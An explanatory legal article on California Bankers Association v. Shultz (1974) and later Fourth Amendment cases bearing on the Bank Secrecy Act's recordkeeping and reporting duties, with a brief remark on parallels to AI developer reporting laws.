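# California Bankers Association v. Shultz and constitutional challenges to Bank Secrecy Act duties

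## The Bank Secrecy Act, its five duties and the 1974 lawsuit

The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) is a 1970 US federal law that requires banks and many other businesses to keep records of their customers' dealings and report some of them to the government. On April 1, 1974, in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a broad constitutional challenge to the Act by six votes to three. Congress has amended the law many times since, and three of its five main duties did not exist at the time of the ruling. The decision is now relevant to AI regulation because legislatures have begun to require companies that train the most capable AI models to file reports and maintain safety programs, and those duties raise some of the same constitutional questions.

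### Why Congress acted

Congress wrote the Bank Secrecy Act largely to overcome the secrecy that some foreign banks offered. Despite its name, the Act gives bank customers no secrecy. The House committee that handled the bill had heard from the Justice Department, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Securities and Exchange Commission and others that Americans were using accounts in countries with strict secrecy laws to evade income tax, get around the securities rules and deposit black-market proceeds from Vietnam. Investigators who encountered such an account had to go through the foreign country's legal process, which was slow and often produced nothing. The committee's report, which the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted at length, put the lost tax revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also repeated a former federal prosecutor's description of the secret foreign account as "the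 largest single tax loophole permitted by American law".

Congress was also concerned about domestic bank records. Banks had traditionally microfilmed the checks drawn on them, but some of the larger ones had stopped or cut back. Congress thought that without the film, the government would have serious trouble enforcing its tax, criminal and regulatory laws. Representative Wright Patman, the measure's author, told the House that the recordkeeping requirements came from the Justice Department and the IRS. Another reason for them, he said, was that banks needed to establish who their depositors were, because a person with a criminal reputation might hold an account without ever making a deposit or withdrawal in person. According to the House report, investigators could get the records only "through existing legal process", such as a subpoena or summons.

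Cash reporting predated the Act. For nearly thirty years, Treasury regulations had required banks to report currency transactions they judged unusual for the customer's line of business. The early rules mentioned transactions of $1,000 or more in bills of $50 and up, or $10,000 or more in any bills. Treasury valued these reports, but their legal basis was a mix of authorities that included the Trading with the Enemy Act, a wartime statute. Congress wanted a firmer legal basis and a more definite standard.

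### Two titles, and penalties that depend on regulations

Title I of the Act deals with recordkeeping. Under the regulations the Supreme Court reviewed, a bank had to record the identity and taxpayer number of its account holders and copy many of the checks drawn on it. Financial institutions in general had to keep records of loans above $5,000 (except those secured by real estate) and of instructions to send more than $10,000 abroad. They had to keep most of these records for five years.

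Title II covers foreign and domestic reporting. Anyone who moved more than $5,000 in cash or similar instruments into or out of the country had to report it, with exceptions for banks, securities dealers and common carriers. Anyone with a foreign account had to disclose it on their yearly tax return. Financial institutions had to report each domestic currency transaction of more than $10,000. Congress re-enacted Title II in 1982 without changing its substance, according to the Justice Department's Criminal Resource Manual, and the sections now begin at 31 U.S.C. 5311. The opinions of the 1970s use the old section numbers.

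Neither title binds anyone by itself. Congress left the details to the Secretary of the Treasury, and the civil and criminal penalties attach only to a breach of his regulations. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that if he had done nothing, "the Act itself would impose no penalties on anyone". This mattered because the regulations were much narrower than the statute. Congress had authorized the Secretary to require domestic reports from both banks and their customers, on cash and other monetary instruments, in any amount. He required them only from financial institutions, and only for currency transactions above $10,000. The trial court and the Supreme Court disagreed mainly over whether judges should test all the power Congress had granted or only the part the Secretary had used.

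The regulations also changed while the lawsuit was under way. Congress enacted the law on October 26, 1970, and Treasury issued its rules on March 31, 1972, to take effect that July. The first version required banks to copy all checks. After consulting banks and government agencies, Treasury exempted checks of $100 or less. An Assistant Secretary expected this change to exempt 90% of personal checks. Treasury also deleted a clause that let the Secretary impose additional duties by written order. Both amendments took effect in January 1973, after the trial court ruled but before the Supreme Court did.

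### The five duties

The modern Act is easiest to follow as five duties, which Congress added at different times:

1. Keep records: since 1970, Treasury has had power to make financial institutions record who their customers are and keep copies of specified documents.
2. Report transactions above a threshold: also since 1970, financial institutions have had to report large cash transactions, normally those above $10,000, on what is now called a currency transaction report (CTR), and individuals have had to report certain foreign accounts and cross-border movements of money.
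3. Report suspicion: the Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act of 1992 introduced the suspicious activity report (SAR), which a bank must file when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime.
4. Run a program: the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986 directed banks to set up procedures for monitoring their own compliance, and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 extended anti-money-laundering (AML) programs to all financial institutions.
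5. Keep reports secret: since 1992 the law has forbidden an institution that files a SAR, and its staff, to tell the people involved in the transaction.

The outline of this growth comes from *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, a list of statutes kept by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau created in 1990 that now administers the Act. The list simplifies in places. For example, it describes the 1992 law as requiring SARs, but section 5318(g) in the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* provides that the Secretary "may require" institutions to report suspicious transactions. As in 1970, Congress authorized Treasury to impose the duty.

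Only the first two duties existed in 1974. Banks had to keep copies of checks and report cash transactions, but the Act did not require them to judge whether a customer was a criminal or to maintain a written AML program. They could also tell a customer that they had filed a currency report. The 1974 decision therefore did not rule on the last three duties, and anyone who cites it to defend them has to argue by analogy.

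Congress has since expanded the Act's stated purpose. In 1970, that purpose was to require records and reports with "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings". The version in force since January 1, 2021, in the U.S. Code's *Records and Reports on Monetary Instruments Transactions* (2020), adds intelligence work against terrorism, the protection of national security and the prevention of money laundering through "reasonably designed risk-based programs". Institutions now have a part in preventing money laundering as well as documenting it.

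### Who files today, and how much

From the start, the 1970 Act let the Secretary extend the recordkeeping rules beyond banks to currency exchanges, credit card systems and businesses that issued money orders or travelers' checks. A 1988 amendment brought car dealers and people who handle real estate closings under the rules for reporting large cash payments. Filers now include banks, casinos and card clubs, money services businesses (such as check cashers and money transmitters), and dealers in precious metals, stones and jewels. Some duties also apply to people outside finance. Any trade or business must report receiving more than $10,000 in cash in one transaction or several related ones, and a US person must report foreign accounts that together exceed $10,000 at any time in the year.

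About 335,000 registered financial institutions and other filers send in BSA reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In that fiscal year, which ended on September 30, 2025, they filed 21.5 million CTRs and 4.8 million SARs. Three years earlier, the totals were 20.6 million and 4.3 million, so CTRs grew by about 4% and SARs by about 12%. There were also 1.8 million foreign-account reports in fiscal year 2025. FinCEN's search tool lets 464 federal, state and local agencies query the reports. Users of that tool and of direct data connections ran more than 63.9 million searches in total that year.

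### What the Constitution protects

The people who went to court in 1972 relied mainly on the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments.

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Courts have also read it to protect the right to join with others for a common cause, and in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) the Supreme Court relied on that right to block Alabama's demand for the NAACP's membership list. The amendment also limits compelled speech, which is speech the government forces a person or company to make. Nobody made a compelled-speech argument in the 1974 case, but it matters a good deal for duties that require a company to state an opinion.

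The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures of their "persons, houses, papers, and effects." Officers normally need a warrant to search a home, and a judge grants one only on probable cause. The rules for demanding business records have long been looser, and much of the argument over the Act concerned which rules apply to a bank's files.

The case involved two clauses of the Fifth Amendment. The Due Process Clause forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. The banks relied on the rule, drawn from this clause, that a law burdening a business must have a reasonable connection to a legitimate public purpose, rather than on the clause's better-known guarantee of fair procedure, such as notice and a hearing. The Self-Incrimination Clause provides that nobody can be forced to be a witness against himself in a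 criminal case. It can cover answers on a government form if they would help to convict the person who fills it in. This privilege belongs to individuals, not to corporations such as incorporated banks.

### The lawsuit

The litigation consisted of two suits and began in San Francisco in June 1972, a few weeks before the regulations took effect. Security National Bank, several individual depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brought the first suit. The lead plaintiff, Fortney H. Stark Jr., was the bank's president and one of its depositors. The ACLU sued both as a bank customer and on behalf of its members who had bank accounts. The California Bankers Association, which had 158 member banks, brought the second suit.

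The depositors' statements about their own finances turned out to matter. Four of them had an interest in foreign bank accounts, and one of them had repeatedly sent instruments worth more than $5,000 out of the country. None claimed to have made a domestic cash transaction above $10,000, which a bank would have to report. The ACLU disclosed only that it kept accounts at a Wells Fargo office in San Francisco.

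At the time, a three-judge panel heard suits of this kind, and its decision could be appealed directly to the Supreme Court. In its *Memorandum of Decision*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California unanimously found no constitutional violation in the recordkeeping rules or the foreign reports, but it split two to one over domestic reporting. The majority objected that the Act let an executive agency demand "the detail of almost every conceivable financial transaction" without a summons, subpoena or warrant, and held that this amounted to an unreasonable search. The order of September 11, 1972, in *Stark v. Connally* (1972), therefore blocked only the domestic reporting provisions. Because the panel decided that issue under the Fourth Amendment, it found it unnecessary to consider the First and Fifth Amendment objections to those provisions.

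Each side had lost part of the case, and three appeals followed. George Shultz had by then replaced John Connally as Secretary of the Treasury, so the case's name changed. The Supreme Court heard argument in all three appeals on January 16, 1974.

| Appeal | Brought by | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 72-985 | California Bankers Association | Recordkeeping, challenged under the Due Process Clause and the First Amendment | Affirmed; the rules stay |
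| No. 72-1196 | Security National Bank, depositors and the ACLU | Recordkeeping and foreign reporting, challenged under the First and Fourth Amendments and the Self-Incrimination Clause | Affirmed; both stay |
| No. 72-1073 | The Secretary of the Treasury | The lower court's ruling against domestic reporting | Reversed; domestic reporting is restored |

Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justices Stewart, White, Blackmun and Powell. Powell also wrote a short concurrence, joined by Blackmun, warning that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise hard constitutional questions for him. Justices Douglas, Brennan and Marshall each wrote a dissent.

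The government had thus won on every part of the Act, but the Court did not settle every constitutional challenge to it. The justices rejected several on their merits, including the banks' due process claim and the Fourth Amendment objections to recordkeeping. They dismissed the depositors' self-incrimination claims against the reporting rules as premature, because no injury was yet concrete enough to judge, and gave much the same answer to the ACLU's First Amendment claims. They also declined to decide whether reporting a customer's cash transaction violates the customer's own Fourth Amendment rights, because no depositor in the case had claimed to make a transaction large enough to report. A timeline on FinCEN's website, like many short accounts, therefore overstates the 1974 ruling when it says the Court held the BSA "to be constitutional".

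## Keeping records: due process and the Fourth Amendment

In 1974, the Court ruled more fully on recordkeeping than on any other part of the Act. The main question it left open was what rights a customer would have when the government sought the records. Two years later, it ruled against the customer on that question, and that ruling still governs ordinary bank records.

### What banks had to keep

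An early draft of the bill would have required the Secretary to make banks copy every item that passed through them. Congress instead required only the records he found highly useful to investigators. By 1974, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, banks had to record the identity and taxpayer number of everyone with a financial interest in an account opened after June 30, 1972. They also had to keep the statements or ledger cards that listed each transaction, and documents showing who could sign on an account. Banks had to copy checks drawn on them for more than $100, but could leave out payroll, dividend, pension and similar checks if the account was likely to average at least 100 checks a month.

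The five-year retention period had one exception: banks had to keep the papers needed to reconstruct a checking account for only two years.

The regulations gave officials very little new power to look at the records. Investigators still had to use existing legal process, as Congress had intended, except when Treasury was checking a bank's compliance and in two other listed cases. Treasury wrote this limit into the rules effective January 1973, and much of the Fourth Amendment ruling depends on it.

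### The due process claim

The banks argued that Title I put an unreasonable burden on them and made them government agents for watching their customers. Justice Rehnquist began his answer with two older cases. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), which concerned the Fair Labor Standards Act, the Court held that because Congress could impose wage and hour rules on employers, it could also make them keep records showing whether they had complied. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), which concerned wartime price controls, the Court said the government could require particular records about an activity if the activity was related closely enough to a public concern that the government could regulate or forbid it.

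Rehnquist then applied the same reasoning to checks. Congress has full power over interstate and foreign commerce, so it could have closed that commerce to negotiable instruments (checks and similar transferable orders to pay) altogether, or made it a crime to send the proceeds of crime by check. If it had done the latter, under *Darby* and *Shapiro* it could also have required everyone who sent a check through interstate commerce to keep a record of it. The banks conceded this last point.

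The banks replied that both cases concerned people whom the law already regulated. An employer kept wage records because the law governed the wages he paid. Title I, they argued, set no rule for how a bank should handle a check. Congress was mainly interested in the bank's customers, so the banks were keeping records of what other people might have done wrong.

The Court gave two answers. The first was that tax law had long imposed similar duties on one party to document another's tax position. Businesses report income they pay to others, corporations report dividends, brokers report their customers' gains and losses, and banks report the interest they pay depositors. In the Bank Secrecy Act, Congress had decided that recordkeeping would serve its purpose without further regulation of banks, and due process did not forbid that choice.

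The Court's second answer was that banks were parties to the transactions, not "conscripted neutrals". A bank is a party to a check drawn on it, and once it accepts or pays the check, it has obligations to the person being paid. Banks also profit from the widespread use of checks. Since the bank was the easiest party to identify, Congress could sensibly require it to keep the records. The Court required only a "sufficient connection" between the problem and the recordkeeping, a lenient test.

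The tax examples are an imperfect match because each covers a type of payment that matters for somebody's tax, whereas Title I covered ordinary checks of every kind above a low threshold. The Court accepted that a substantial share of checks might never help any investigation, and pointed to the $100 floor as a limit. The California Bankers Association said the floor was meaningless because a microfilm camera cannot distinguish a $90 check from a $900 one. The Court replied that banks could sort the checks first, which many had machines to do, or film everything if they preferred.

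### The cost, and the federal insurance

The banks also argued that the expense alone violated due process. The Court thought they pressed this "somewhat halfheartedly" and noted that they cited no cases for it. The only figures in the record came from Bank of America, one of the largest banks in the country, with 997 branches and $29 billion in deposits. In 1971 it spent $392,000, including startup costs, to comply with the microfilming requirements. That was about 0.2% of its net income of more than $178 million, or roughly $393 a branch.

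This is thin evidence for the industry as a whole. Treasury did not issue its rules until 1972, so a 1971 figure cannot show the annual cost of complying with them. A very large bank was also close to the best case. Testimony to Congress put the cost of filming a check at about 0.05 cents or less for large banks and 0.15 cents for small ones. At those rates, filming 20 billion checks a year, the low estimate of national volume, would have cost $10 million to $30 million. The added cost was lower because many banks already filmed their checks, and Justice Douglas put the bill at over $6 million a year. None of these amounts looks ruinous, and the Court called the burden "far from unreasonable". But it did not say how large a burden would be too great, and it had no evidence from a bank struggling to comply.

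In the same paragraph the Court left open what questions would arise if Congress had relied only on its power over interstate commerce, a reservation that summaries of the case often omit. The Court did not need to consider those questions because Security National Bank said in its complaint that it was insured, and nobody claimed that any bank in the case lacked federal insurance. For insured banks, the Court reasoned, Congress was "simply imposing a condition on the spending of public funds", and it cited two 1937 decisions on the Social Security Act.

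It is unclear how far this reservation limits the due process ruling. It appears in the discussion of cost, so it may limit only the ruling on cost, but its wording refers more broadly to imposing the recordkeeping requirements as such. It is also hard to reconcile with the preceding pages, where Rehnquist rested the connection between checks and crime on the commerce power. On the narrow reading, an uninsured business can still lose under *Darby* and *Shapiro*, but may argue that its compliance costs are an open question. On the broad reading, the whole due process ruling covers only insured institutions. Title I reached beyond banks, but no other kind of financial business was before the Court.

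### Why keeping a record was not a search

The depositors mainly argued that a bank copying checks on Treasury's orders acts for the government and so "seizes" its customers' records. The Court agreed that the bank was compelled to make the copies, but gave three reasons why this did not make the copying a search or a seizure.

Title I did not require banks to send the government any information, and officials could get the records only through existing legal process. The records covered transactions to which the bank was a party, and many banks had already kept them voluntarily because they were useful to the business. The Court had also held in 1925 that an IRS summons to a bank violated the Fourth Amendment rights of neither the bank nor the taxpayer under investigation. Customers who had no protected interest when a bank handed over its records could hardly have one when it only made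 them.

Not all of these reasons apply to other laws. The first would no longer hold if Congress gave agencies direct access to the files. The second depends on the record-keeper having taken part in the transaction, and is weaker for a company required to collect facts it would never otherwise have gathered.

The plaintiffs also argued that the Secretary could, in theory, have used the deleted clause about written orders to demand an immediate report of everything the banks had stored. The Court replied that the clause was gone, that the Secretary had never used it in this way, and that Congress had probably never given him such a power. It also rejected the self-incrimination challenge to recordkeeping, since incorporated banks lack the privilege and a depositor cannot invoke his own when the evidence comes from someone else. The banks complained that the records would weaken a depositor's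 ability to contest an IRS summons, but the Court would not consider this until the IRS issued one.

### The dissents

Justice Douglas wrote that, in a sense, "a person is defined by the checks he writes". An agent who reads them learns who someone's doctors, lawyers, creditors and political allies are, what religion he follows and which magazines he reads. Social security numbers tied the records together, and Douglas expected computers to let an official retrieve them at the push of a button. He thought copying everybody's checks made sense only if one assumed "that every citizen is a crook", and he argued that a law reaching this far into people's beliefs and associations had to be drawn narrowly to fit the problem.

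Douglas also had an answer to *Darby* and *Shapiro*. Until 1970, he said, the government had required records only to monitor the record-keeper or his business. Even then, under *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the records had to be of a kind people customarily kept, they had to have a public purpose, and the area of inquiry had to be regulatory and essentially noncriminal. Douglas thought Title I failed all three requirements. His argument on the first was weak, since many banks had filmed checks for years. His argument on the third is harder to dismiss, because criminal investigation was one of the Act's declared purposes. The majority responded that Congress may legislate to enforce its criminal laws as well as to create them, and that such a purpose does not by itself make a law suspect.

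Douglas asked where the principle would stop, since records from bookstores, hardware stores and drugstores might help investigators too. In the part of his dissent on reporting, he imagined a law that made telephone companies record every call and give the recordings to any federal agency that asked. He was sure the Court would strike it down at once, and he thought a checking account could reveal as much as the calls. The comparison is stronger against the reporting rules than against the recordkeeping rules, because stored records at least formally stayed with the bank until someone served a summons or subpoena. Justice Brennan joined Douglas on recordkeeping and also objected that Congress had given the Secretary too broad and indefinite a power under a law with criminal penalties.

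Justice Marshall rejected the majority's distinction between keeping records and collecting them. He saw the copying as the first step in acquiring private papers, because Congress wanted the records kept so that the government could examine them later. In his view, forcing an unwilling bank to photocopy a customer's checks was no different from forcing a private person to break into the customer's home and photocopy them there. He relied on *Boyd v. United States* (1886), which treated the compulsory production of a man's private papers as a Fourth Amendment matter. He considered the compelled copying a government search, carried out without a warrant, probable cause or any link to an investigation.

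Marshall did not think it mattered that the bank was a party to the transaction. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Court had protected a man's conversation in a public phone booth because a caller who pays the toll may assume that his words will not be broadcast to the world. Marshall argued that a bank customer similarly keeps some privacy in a check she gives the bank for a limited purpose. She expects the bank to look at it in order to credit or debit her account, but not to keep a copy for years so that the government can read it.

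Marshall also had evidence that the legal-process limit was not working. The government admitted in its brief that banks had voluntarily let investigators see records without a summons. In 1972 the head of the Justice Department's organized crime section had told a Senate subcommittee that the FBI got bank records without legal process "with some degree of frequency". Marshall thought even a bank that insisted on a subpoena would protect its customers too late, because the seizure took place when the bank copied their records. He called the majority's approach a charade in which claims were "premature until such time as they can be deemed too late". This is slightly unfair, because the majority had rejected the Fourth Amendment challenge to recordkeeping outright. But it had also told depositors to wait for a summons before contesting one, while citing cases under which they would then lose.

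### *Miller* and the third-party doctrine

The Court bore out Marshall's prediction in *United States v. Miller* (1976). Investigators had obtained a depositor's canceled checks and deposit slips from his bank, and the Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. According to Justice Elena Kagan's summary of the reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the depositor had voluntarily conveyed the information to the bank, where employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. By revealing his affairs to the bank, he took the risk that it would pass them on to the government. The Court applied the same rule to the numbers a telephone subscriber dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine.

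Together, the 1974 and 1976 decisions leave the customer with no Fourth Amendment claim either when the bank makes a record or when the government obtains it. She cannot object to the bank making the record, partly because the government must still use legal process to see it. She cannot object when the government uses that process, because the record belongs to the bank. This second conclusion relies on her having shared the information voluntarily. Her choice to use a bank is at least partly voluntary, but it does less to explain why the bank still has a copy years later, which may be only because Treasury requires one.

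The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 gave customers some statutory protection, which Congress can narrow or repeal. In the opinion piece *Your phone has no Fourth Amendment*, Rogers (2026) calls the act the last serious effort to set standards for government access to personal financial records and criticizes Congress for not updating it for a digital economy.

### *Carpenter* and the cryptocurrency test

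*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) set the first major limit on the doctrine. Police had obtained records of the cell towers to which a suspect's phone had connected. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search, even though a wireless company had created and stored them. It reasoned that the records were far more revealing than the checks in *Miller* or the dialed numbers in *Smith*, because they traced a person's movements into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. It also reasoned that people do not really share this information, because a phone generates it automatically and modern life is hard to manage without a phone. The Court described location data as "qualitatively different" from telephone numbers and bank records, and so distinguished *Miller* without overruling it.

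James Harper tried to extend the exception to financial records. He had held Bitcoin in an account at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, until he emptied it in 2015. The next year, the IRS served Coinbase with a "John Doe" summons, a demand for records about a group of unnamed customers, according to Baker McKenzie's *There Is Nothing Wrong with the IRS Serving John Doe Summonses* (2024). Coinbase resisted, and a court ordered it to comply with a narrower version. In 2019 the IRS wrote to Harper that he "may not have properly reported" his virtual currency transactions, as Accounting Today's *SCOTUS rebuffs bid to protect Coinbase user data from IRS* reports. Harper, who says he had paid all the tax he owed, sued.

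Harper lost in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit on September 24, 2024. In *Harper v. Werfel*, Lipez (2024), writing for the court, applied the third-party doctrine to Coinbase's records much as *Miller* had applied it to a bank's. *Carpenter*, decided six years earlier, did not change the result. The ABA Banking Journal reports that Harper also argued that the IRS violated due process by getting his data without giving him notice or a chance to respond. The court answered that the IRS had not deprived him of any protected property or liberty interest, since he had shared the information with Coinbase voluntarily.

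Harper's lawyers, Li, Vecchione and Chenoweth (2025), asked the Supreme Court to take the case in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, and Berry, Skorup and Bondank (2025) supported the request in *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner*. The government opposed it in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Haungs and colleagues, 2025), which emphasized who had made the records by framing the question as whether Harper had a protected interest in records "created and maintained by a third-party virtual-currency exchange". The justices declined to hear the case on June 30, 2025 (Law360, *James Harper, Petitioner v. Michael Faulkender, Acting Commissioner of Internal Revenue Service*, 2025). The case's name changed as the IRS changed commissioners. The denial set no national precedent, but it left the First Circuit's ruling in place.

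### *Chatrie* and the argument over *Miller*

A year later the Court extended *Carpenter* considerably. Police investigating a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google identify phones near the scene. The data came from Location History, a Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, and it led police to Okello Chatrie. On June 29, 2026, the Court held that obtaining even two hours of this data was a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for other reasons, and three justices dissented. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the court of appeals.

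Kagan did not overrule *Miller*. She described its holding, repeated *Carpenter*'s contrast between location data and bank records, and concluded that Location History belongs with the protected location data. So after *Chatrie*, a subpoena for ordinary account records is still not a search of the customer.

Parts of Kagan's opinion may nonetheless support future challenges to *Miller*. She wrote that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do", and for many people those things include banking. A court could respond that the bank's own ledger of transfers is the same kind of record whether the customer used a phone or a teller. Kagan did not address that question. She also argued that even brief location data can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, a criminal defense lawyer or a political rally. Payments to the same people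 would reveal much the same facts, as Douglas argued in 1974.

Gorsuch doubted that most Americans expect no privacy in records held by their banks, pharmacists or doctors, and asked on what authority judges could tell them not to expect it. He also asked why the location data was not "truly shared" if bank records are, and whether the Court meant to abandon the third-party doctrine quietly. TeachPrivacy's *Is the Fourth Amendment Third Party Doctrine Dead?* (2026) takes up the same question, and was written while its author was revising the co-written casebook *Information Privacy Law* to include the case.

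Gorsuch would drop the test of reasonable expectations and ask whether the government searched someone's "papers" or "effects", as the Fourth Amendment puts it. He drew on two 2016 law review articles by Maureen Brady and Laura Donohue, who found that early sources used "effects" to mean personal property. Property can remain yours while someone else holds it, as when you hand your car keys to a valet. Google's users could edit, export and delete their location logs, and Google had promised to keep others out, so Gorsuch thought the logs belonged to the users. This approach might not help bank customers. A depositor cannot edit or delete the bank's ledger, and Congress wrote Title I to make sure that the bank keeps its copies. Her claim would be stronger for a document she had written herself, such as a check, than for the bank's own record of her transactions.

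The fullest recent defense of *Miller* is Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in *Chatrie*. He argued that nobody treated an order to produce documents as a search before the late nineteenth century, and that until *Carpenter* the Fourth Amendment protected only a person's own papers, not those of a business that person dealt with. He also argued that people do not own the historical facts about what they did. He suggested that if a man wrote a memoir of his crimes, the police could still ask his proofreader whether the man had been at the credit union during the robbery.

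In a part of the dissent that Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined, Alito added that the bank in *Miller* was not a neutral custodian, because it had a continuing business relationship with the depositor and made the records for its own purposes. The depositor therefore accepted the risk that the bank would share them. This reasoning fits a bank's working ledger better than a film of old checks that the bank might have thrown away if Title I had not required it to keep them. Alito's other main point was that, for decades after *Katz*, the Court had recognized that legislatures bore primary responsibility for regulating new methods of investigation, and had been slow to add constitutional rules where legislatures had set up reasonable schemes.

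## Reporting transactions above a threshold

Under the reporting rules, information goes to the government automatically, whether or not anyone suspects the customer. The Court had answered the challenge to recordkeeping mainly by noting that officials still needed legal process to see the files, so it could not rely on that answer here. It upheld the reporting rules for other reasons, which depend heavily on the kind and size of transaction the government asks about.

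### What people and banks had to report

Anyone who moved more than $5,000 across the border had to report the amount, the date, the type of instrument and the person it came from. People who received that much from abroad had to file the same report. The government could confiscate money that crossed the border without a report or with a materially false one. People also had to disclose a foreign account on their tax returns, even if they only had authority to sign on it.

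A bank had to report each domestic cash transaction above $10,000 to the Internal Revenue Service on a form that gave the name, address, occupation and social security number of the person making the transaction and of anyone that person was acting for. The form also listed the nature of the transaction, the denominations of the bills and the identification the customer had shown. A bank did not have to report an established customer's cash transactions if they were normal for his line of business, but it had to give Treasury the names of such customers on demand. Other federal agencies could see a report if they asked in writing, described the information they wanted and identified the investigation it was for.

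### Judging the rule Treasury had issued

The trial court had struck down the domestic reporting provisions because of everything the statute would allow the Secretary of the Treasury to require. The U.S. Supreme Court held that judges had to consider instead what he had actually required, because ruling on powers he had never used would amount to an advisory opinion about a hypothetical case.

The Court reviewed the reporting regulation rather than everything the statute might authorize. This removed the most alarming possibilities from the case, such as a report on every personal check, and left only large cash transactions at financial institutions. It also limited the government's victory to one regulation with a $10,000 threshold, so if Treasury uses the same statute to demand much broader reporting, the new demand needs its own constitutional test.

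### Foreign reports and the border

The plaintiffs compared the foreign reports to a general warrant, the open-ended search authority that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. They cited *Stanford v. Texas* (1965), in which the Court condemned a warrant to search a man's home for books, papers and recordings about the Communist Party of Texas. Justice Rehnquist answered that the regulations did not let officials rummage through anyone's files and that the reports were about "commerce, not literature".

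Rehnquist then argued from tax law, noting that in 1911 the Court had upheld a statute requiring corporations to file tax returns that the government could publish. If every duty to report violated the Fourth Amendment, he reasoned, sixty years of income tax returns would be in doubt. He said he did not need the trial court's theory that the government has more freedom to conduct surveillance in foreign affairs. Congress has full power over foreign commerce, and officers may examine travelers and their belongings at the border, so he saw no reason why the government could not require a report of the money crossing it. The rules also singled out transactions that involved substantial sums and had the greatest potential for evading American law.

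The border argument works well for a suitcase of cash but is less convincing for a Zurich bank account whose owner never leaves California. The tax argument helps with the account because the owner disclosed it on a tax return. Justice Douglas thought the border cases were irrelevant because they concerned officers stopping people who were entering or leaving the country. He also objected to the emphasis on large sums, writing that the Court could not seriously suggest that the value of what the government seizes affects whether it needs a warrant.

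### Domestic reports and *Morton Salt*

For the domestic reports, Rehnquist relied mainly on *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered twenty companies and a trade association to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order to stop certain practices. The Court upheld the demand. It reasoned that corporations cannot claim the same privacy as individuals because they receive privileges from the government, and that an agency may check that they are obeying the law even if its only reason is "official curiosity".

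*Morton Salt* set a limit on agency demands for information, which lawyers usually state as a three-part test. The agency must have authority to make the inquiry, its demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. All three parts rest on a general requirement that the disclosure be reasonable.

Rehnquist quoted the test, and his reasoning covers each part, though he did not take them one at a time. The authority came from Congress, which had authorized the reports, and from the Secretary's regulation. The demand was definite because the regulation set a fixed dollar threshold and the form listed what the bank had to find out. The information was relevant because Congress had concluded that criminals were misusing large cash transactions, and the regulation covered only those that were "abnormally large".

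The Court also repeated that a bank is a party to its customers' transactions and earns money from them. But Rehnquist conceded that a bank might not collect this much detail for its own purposes, and that the rules had it asking customers for information "simply because the Government wants it". He accepted this because the information was limited, clearly described and related to a believable problem.

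*Morton Salt* is an imperfect precedent for the banks' reporting duty. The salt companies had to report on their own compliance with an existing order, while the banks were under no such order and had to report their customers' cash transactions. Rehnquist did not discuss this difference at this point in the opinion. His treatment of the bank as a party to the transaction comes closest to an answer, but it does not address the customer's own rights.

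### The depositors with nothing to report

The depositors could not bring a Fourth Amendment claim against the reporting rules, because none had alleged making a reportable cash transaction and the Court would not assume that an ordinary depositor ever would. By contrast, having an account was enough to challenge the recordkeeping rules, because those affected every depositor to some degree. The banks could not make the Fourth Amendment claim on their customers' behalf either. Rehnquist added in a footnote that he did not mean to imply that a depositor with a reportable transaction would win.

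The same problem kept the Court from deciding whether customers were entitled to know about a report. Under the statute, a report was to come "both" from the institution and from one or more of the other parties, "as the Secretary may require". The plaintiffs read this to mean that the customer had to sign the form or file one too, and would therefore learn of the report. The House committee had read the provision that way, while the Senate committee thought the Secretary could choose who reported. The Court held only that the lack of a notice rule violated no right of the banks, which were free to tell their customers.

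*Miller* has since made a customer's claim much harder to win, but it concerned records that investigators had subpoenaed, not automatic reports. Neither *Shultz* nor *Miller* squarely holds that Treasury may require a report on any transaction it chooses without affecting the customer's rights.

### Powell's limit and Brennan's objection

Justice Powell wrote in his concurrence that "a significant extension" of the reporting rules would trouble him. Financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs, he reasoned, and at some point the government's intrusion would infringe legitimate expectations of privacy. He was especially concerned that officials could get the reports without going to a judge, which left the balance between public and private interests to "unreviewed executive discretion".

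Five justices (Powell, Blackmun and the three dissenters) had at least serious doubts about a much broader reporting rule. Still, Powell's statement is not a binding limit on the ruling, because he and Blackmun joined the six-vote majority opinion in full. Powell also gave no figure for how far Treasury could go. Two years later he wrote the Court's opinion in *Miller*. The two positions are compatible if his main concern was the absence of legal process, since the investigators in *Miller* had at least served subpoenas.

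Justice Brennan's objection that Congress had given the Secretary too broad a power, backed by criminal penalties, also applied to the reports. He thought elected legislators should make policy that could affect the fundamental rights of most citizens. He would have struck down both the reporting and recordkeeping provisions because they worked together. The Secretary's choice of a $10,000 threshold did not matter to him, because he objected to letting the Secretary choose. Justice Douglas agreed in substance, and Justice Marshall agreed in general.

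Brennan's argument had little force under the majority's method, because if judges look only at the regulation, a broad grant of power does no harm until an official uses it. Brennan thought the harm came earlier, when Congress handed the decision to the Secretary. His approach would protect people before a later Secretary with different ideas acted, while the majority's would let them sue only afterward.

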